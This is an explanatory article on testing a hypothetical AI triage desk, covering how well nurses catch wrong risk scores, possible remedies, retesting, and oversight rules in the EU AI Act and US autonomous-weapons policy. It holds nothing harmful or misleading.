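| (a) Score right: nurses recognise at least 90% of emergencies | 93% | Pass |
| (b) Score wrong: no more than 5 points below unaided nurses | 65%, against 80% unaided | Fail |
| (c) At least 90% of cases decided within 30 minutes | 95% at six cases an hour, 78% at nine | Pass at normal volume only |
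| (d) Nurse notices a frozen feed within 10 minutes | 14 minutes in the median trial | Fail |

Chance doesn't explain the failure on (b). With 58 nurses in each group, the margin of error is about seven points, so the true loss is probably between 8 and 22 points, which is over the limit of five.

The three failures have different causes. In the three-step trial, most of the harm from wrong scores came from nurses who had recognised the emergency and then changed their minds, so the likely problem is how the screen presents the score. The desk fails (c) because one nurse can't clear nine cases an hour quickly enough, and (d) because a frozen reading looks like a steady patient's. A second nurse would shorten the queue, but she would see the same low score and frozen reading.

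### Five possible decisions

Organisations that commissioned Joint Activity Tests used the results to decide whether to accept a technology, reject it or invest further in it, according to AI Frontiers. The hospital can respond to a failed mark in five ways.

**Rejecting the score** would return nurses to recognising 80% of emergencies instead of 91.6%. At six cases an hour, with one in ten an emergency, the desk sees about 430 emergencies a month, and nurses would miss about 50 more of them. Rejection therefore protects the patients with wrong scores, but nurses would miss emergencies in a larger number of other patients. It makes sense if nobody can fix the frozen feed, because a fault like that can make many scores wrong at once.

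**The hospital could restrict its use.** Suppose that 30 of every 50 wrong scores belong to patients on a drug that keeps the heart rate steady, and that these patients account for 100 of every 1,000 emergencies. If the hospital hides their scores, nurses recognise 911 emergencies in 1,000 instead of 916, but only 20 patients in 1,000 get a misleading score instead of 50. The desk still fails (b) because nurses still lose 15 points when they see a wrong score.

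**Add staff.** With two nurses sharing the queue, the desk would decide over 99% of cases in time at nine an hour.

**Redesigning the screen or the workflow** is the only response that could fix (b) without giving up the benefit of correct scores, but the hospital would then have a new, untested decision structure.

**Retesting without changing anything** is reasonable if the test itself was faulty, for example because the list of correct answers contained an error. It isn't reasonable to repeat a valid test until the desk passes, because a desk whose true loss is exactly five points has a 2.5% chance of passing each test but a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten.

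### Comparing remedies

To choose a redesign, the hospital should test each option with the same wrong scores, freeze and surge, but with different nurses. It should also follow Liu's rule of reporting results with correct advice, because switching the score off would give the desk a perfect result on (b) and a clear failure on (a).

These figures are invented, but their general pattern follows the published experiments:

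| Version of the desk | Recognised, score right | Recognised, score wrong | Recognised, all emergencies | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 93% | 65% | 91.6% | 5.0 |
| Nurse judges first | 92% | 78% | 91.3% | 5.5 |
| Score only on request | 87% | 77% | 86.5% | 4.8 |
| Score with an explanation | 94% | 66% | 92.6% | 5.4 |
| General warning that the score may be wrong | 90% | 68% | 88.9% | 5.1 |
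| Training | 93% | 67% | 91.7% | 5.0 |

**Requiring a first judgement** is the only remedy here that meets both (a) and (b). This is consistent with the timed alien puzzles, in which people copied fewer of the AI's faulty recommendations if they had answered first. But if it adds half a minute to each case, the share decided in time falls from 95% to 91% at six cases an hour, and from 78% to 62% at nine. If the first judgement took more than about 40 seconds, the desk would fail (c) even at normal volume. Nurses may also come to treat the first answer as a formality, so the test has to last long enough for that habit to appear.

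**Showing the score only on request** did well in an experiment by Nair and colleagues, which Liu cites. People who asked for the AI's help were less susceptible to misleading advice than people who received help without asking. But a nurse asks when she is in doubt, so she won't ask if she has confidently overlooked an emergency, which is when a correct score would help most.

Explanations have helped people accept correct advice more than they have helped them reject wrong advice, as the section on disagreement described. Liu's reanalysis of a logical-reasoning experiment also found that explanations had almost no effect on accuracy when the AI was wrong (p = .981).

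A specific **warning**, such as a message that an oxygen reading is 20 minutes old, gives the nurse a reason to doubt that patient's score. A general notice that scores may be wrong doesn't help the nurse tell which ones to doubt. In a study by Tatasciore and Loft, also cited by Liu, greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, while feedback meant to correct their trust in it added little. A specific warning is a good remedy for the frozen feed, but it can't fix (b), because the software can't detect that those scores are wrong.

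### The tutorial experiment

Training is often the easiest remedy to introduce, and the logical-reasoning experiment in *Knowing About Knowing* tested one version of it. Participants answered two batches of questions with an AI's advice. Between the batches, some completed a tutorial that showed their final answers beside the AI's advice and gave feedback on their performance. The tutorial was meant to correct inflated views of their own ability and to show that the AI could be wrong.

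Liu reanalysed the answers of 249 people. Among tutorial participants who had misjudged their own performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. Some of that improvement would probably have happened even without the tutorial, because people selected for a poor first estimate tend to make a better second one.

The tutorial did not measurably change accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong. Its estimated effect was a loss of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 6.0. Liu also found little sign that the effect depended on how people had judged themselves at the start. Knowing one's own ability more accurately evidently isn't enough to recognise a particular piece of bad advice.

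The interval runs from a loss of nine points to a gain of six, which is too wide to show that the tutorial had no effect. But the desk needs ten more points to meet mark (b), and even a gain of six would fall short. If nurses responded as these participants did, a similar tutorial would not be enough by itself. Training nurses on the model's typical mistakes might do better than general feedback, but the experiment didn't test that.

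### The decision on the desk

Given these results, the hospital should not approve the desk as tested. It should build the version where the nurse judges first and add an automatic warning for any reading more than five minutes old.

It also has to decide how to run the desk in the meantime. If building and testing the new version takes two months, the desk will see about 860 emergencies. Unaided nurses would miss about 100 more of these than nurses using the present score, so waiting for a desk that meets every mark is not necessarily the cautious choice.

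Restricted use is a reasonable compromise, on three conditions:

- The warning for old readings has passed its own freeze trial, including a count of false alarms from brief network delays.
- A second nurse joins whenever the desk gets more than seven cases an hour.
- Nurses see no scores for patients on the drug that misleads the model.

This keeps about 96 of the 100 extra emergencies. Because the desk still fails (b), the person responsible for patient safety should sign a written exception with an end date. Raising the limit from five points to 15 would have the same effect on patients today, but it would also let every later version pass.

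The hospital then runs the full test on the new version, with new nurses and new cases, because the comparison of remedies was only large enough to pick a candidate. A version that loses two points on wrong scores is within the limit, but the hospital needs a test of the size calculated in the previous section to be reasonably sure that the loss is that small. If the new version fails, the exception still ends on its date, and the hospital has to choose again with better evidence.

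### Is it enough to fix each fault?

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue in AI Frontiers that patching alone can't be relied on to make unexpected problems rarer or less serious. No test before deployment can cover the full variety of real situations, so some faults will always remain, and a patch can also create new ones. They conclude that evaluations should focus on helping professionals recognise and recover from failures nobody foresaw.

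The premises are sound, but they support a weaker conclusion. A patch that leaves some faults in place can still prevent most of the harm if a few faults cause most of the errors. At the desk, correcting the model for patients on the heart drug would reduce wrong scores from 50 to 20 per 1,000 emergencies. If nurses still recognised 65% of the 20 emergencies with wrong scores, and 93% of the 30 with corrected scores, they would miss about nine of the original 50 instead of 17 or 18. Nurses might catch a smaller share of wrong scores as these became rarer, but even if they recognised only half of the 20, they would miss about 12 of the 50. They would miss more than before the patch only if they recognised fewer than about 23% of the 20.

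The argument that patches create new faults is stronger. An update that corrects 30 wrong scores and introduces ten new ones is an improvement on average, but the ten may be for patients whose scores nurses have learned to trust. That is a good reason to retest after every patch, using both the old cases and some that the developer has never seen. If the developer has all of the test cases, the model can improve on those without improving on the wards.

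Fixing a known fault in the software may be much easier than improving people's ability to notice an unknown one. In the nurse study by Morey and colleagues, participants did not reliably recognise when predictions were wrong, and the tutorial described above did not measurably help people resist wrong advice.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires officials to verify, before approving certain autonomous weapons for use, that developers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department's guidebook recommends testing continuously, from the first requirements until after a system has entered service.

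Morey and colleagues are right that a list of corrected faults is weak evidence about the next one. The hospital can test for this by including a fault in each round that neither the designers nor the nurses have prepared for. In one round, it could swap two patients' readings. If nurses handle the familiar faults better each year but still miss the surprise fault, the repairs have not made them better at handling unexpected faults.

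### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular model, group of users and workload. The hospital should decide in advance which changes require a new test and which parts to repeat:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | (a) and (b), with cases that the new version gets wrong |
| New staff, or nurses from another specialty | The unaided baseline, then (a) and (b) |
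| More patients or fewer nurses | (c), then (b) at the higher volume |
| New sensors or a new data network | (d), and the trials of drifting and missing data |
| New screen or procedure | All four marks |
| A year without any of these changes | The fallback and a sample of the other trials |

A model update needs particular care because average accuracy can improve while the errors move to different patients. Suppose the old version was wrong on 50 emergencies in 1,000 and the new one is wrong on 40. If only ten patients are in both groups, 30 people who would have had a correct score now have a wrong one. The old trial shows only how nurses handled the old model's mistakes, and they may find the new model's mistakes more convincing.

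The hospital can't run a full test for every minor update. It can first replay its stored cases through the new version automatically, which takes little staff time. If hardly any scores change, a small trial with nurses may be enough.

The US directive has a similar rule for weapons. Any change made after the first operational tests requires new testing to ensure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features, with automated tools used whenever feasible. These tools can check the software, but not whether an operator still catches its mistakes. A previously approved weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. That list doesn't include new crews or heavier workloads. Weapons that need senior review must also be monitored for changes in environment, data and use.

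### Checking the result in daily use

Between tests, the hospital can use drills and logs to check whether the desk still works as the test predicted. A drill repeats one trial on an ordinary shift, and the nurse isn't told when. For example, a supervisor might freeze the display of a simulated patient, start a clock and see whether the nurse phones the ward. An extra nurse should watch the real patients during the drill. The hospital can also plant cases with wrong scores to check how the nurse responds, much as airport screening uses artificial threats.

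The log should record for each case:

- when it opened and when the nurse decided it
- the score, and how old the readings behind it were
- the nurse's first and final answers
- any override or call to a ward, with the reason
- what happened to the patient

Requiring a first judgement also puts both of the nurse's answers on record, so the hospital can calculate RAIR and RSR from everyday work and see whether nurses are giving up correct judgements more often than they did in the test.

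The log accumulates data slowly because only about 22 emergencies a month have a wrong score at the normal rate. The estimated share of these that nurses recognize has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points after one month and about five after a year. The log can show a collapse in recognition within weeks but not a gradual decline, so the hospital also needs drills and repeat tests.

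Incident reports also leave out problems that staff don't notice. If the score was low and the nurse agreed, nobody at the desk has a reason to file a report. The hospital should therefore start from outcomes as well. It can check what the screen showed in the hours before every cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care. The same review should include near misses, such as when a ward nurse happened to spot a patient the desk had overlooked, because the desk failed even though the patient did well.

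The hospital also needs to decide in advance, as with the pass marks, which results would make it act. Otherwise, each bad month can look like an exception. For example, it might switch the score off if more than 15% of scores in a month are wrong, or if two drills in a row miss the ten-minute limit.

### What the law requires

Most legal requirements for human oversight concern whether a person is able to intervene. Few require anyone to measure whether people do so successfully.

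Three articles of the EU's AI Act set separate duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires a risk management process, and testing against predefined metrics and thresholds before a system goes on the market. These thresholds resemble pass marks, but the tests don't have to include the people who will use the system. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience to errors that arise when the system interacts with people. A developer could show that nurses are able to override every score without measuring how often they override correct ones.

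Morey and colleagues criticise Article 14 for calling for oversight without examining how AI affects human decisions. This is slightly too harsh, since the article does refer to automation bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, including emergency patient triage, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The hospital would need legal advice on which date applies to the desk.

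The US directive on autonomous weapons goes further in one respect. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and undergo realistic testing. Before autonomous weapons that need senior approval can enter service, officials must also verify that the weapons' interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgement. This seems hard to demonstrate without operators, but the directive does not specify how many should take part or whether they must be given wrong recommendations.

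That requirement also has large exceptions. Weapons that only engage targets selected by an operator don't need the senior review, even if software suggests the targets. Supervised systems that defend an installation against a sudden or massed attack are also exempt, which seems to include Patriot in its automatic mode. So the most explicit requirement for a demonstration with people does not cover two of the arrangements in which people have trouble correcting a machine.

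The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and then reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June and puts the deadline at 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

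*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), contains the clearest call for tests with people. It recommends that manufacturers have representative users carry out critical tasks with the final design under realistic conditions, and suggests at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. The guidance isn't binding law, and it predates current AI tools, so it sets no test for wrong advice. The tests it recommends are also meant to find errors and their causes, not to estimate how often errors occur. If 15 nurses each saw one wrong score and none of them followed it, the true rate at which nurses follow wrong scores could still be as high as 18%. A manufacturer could therefore test the number of people the FDA suggests and still be far from knowing whether the desk meets mark (b).
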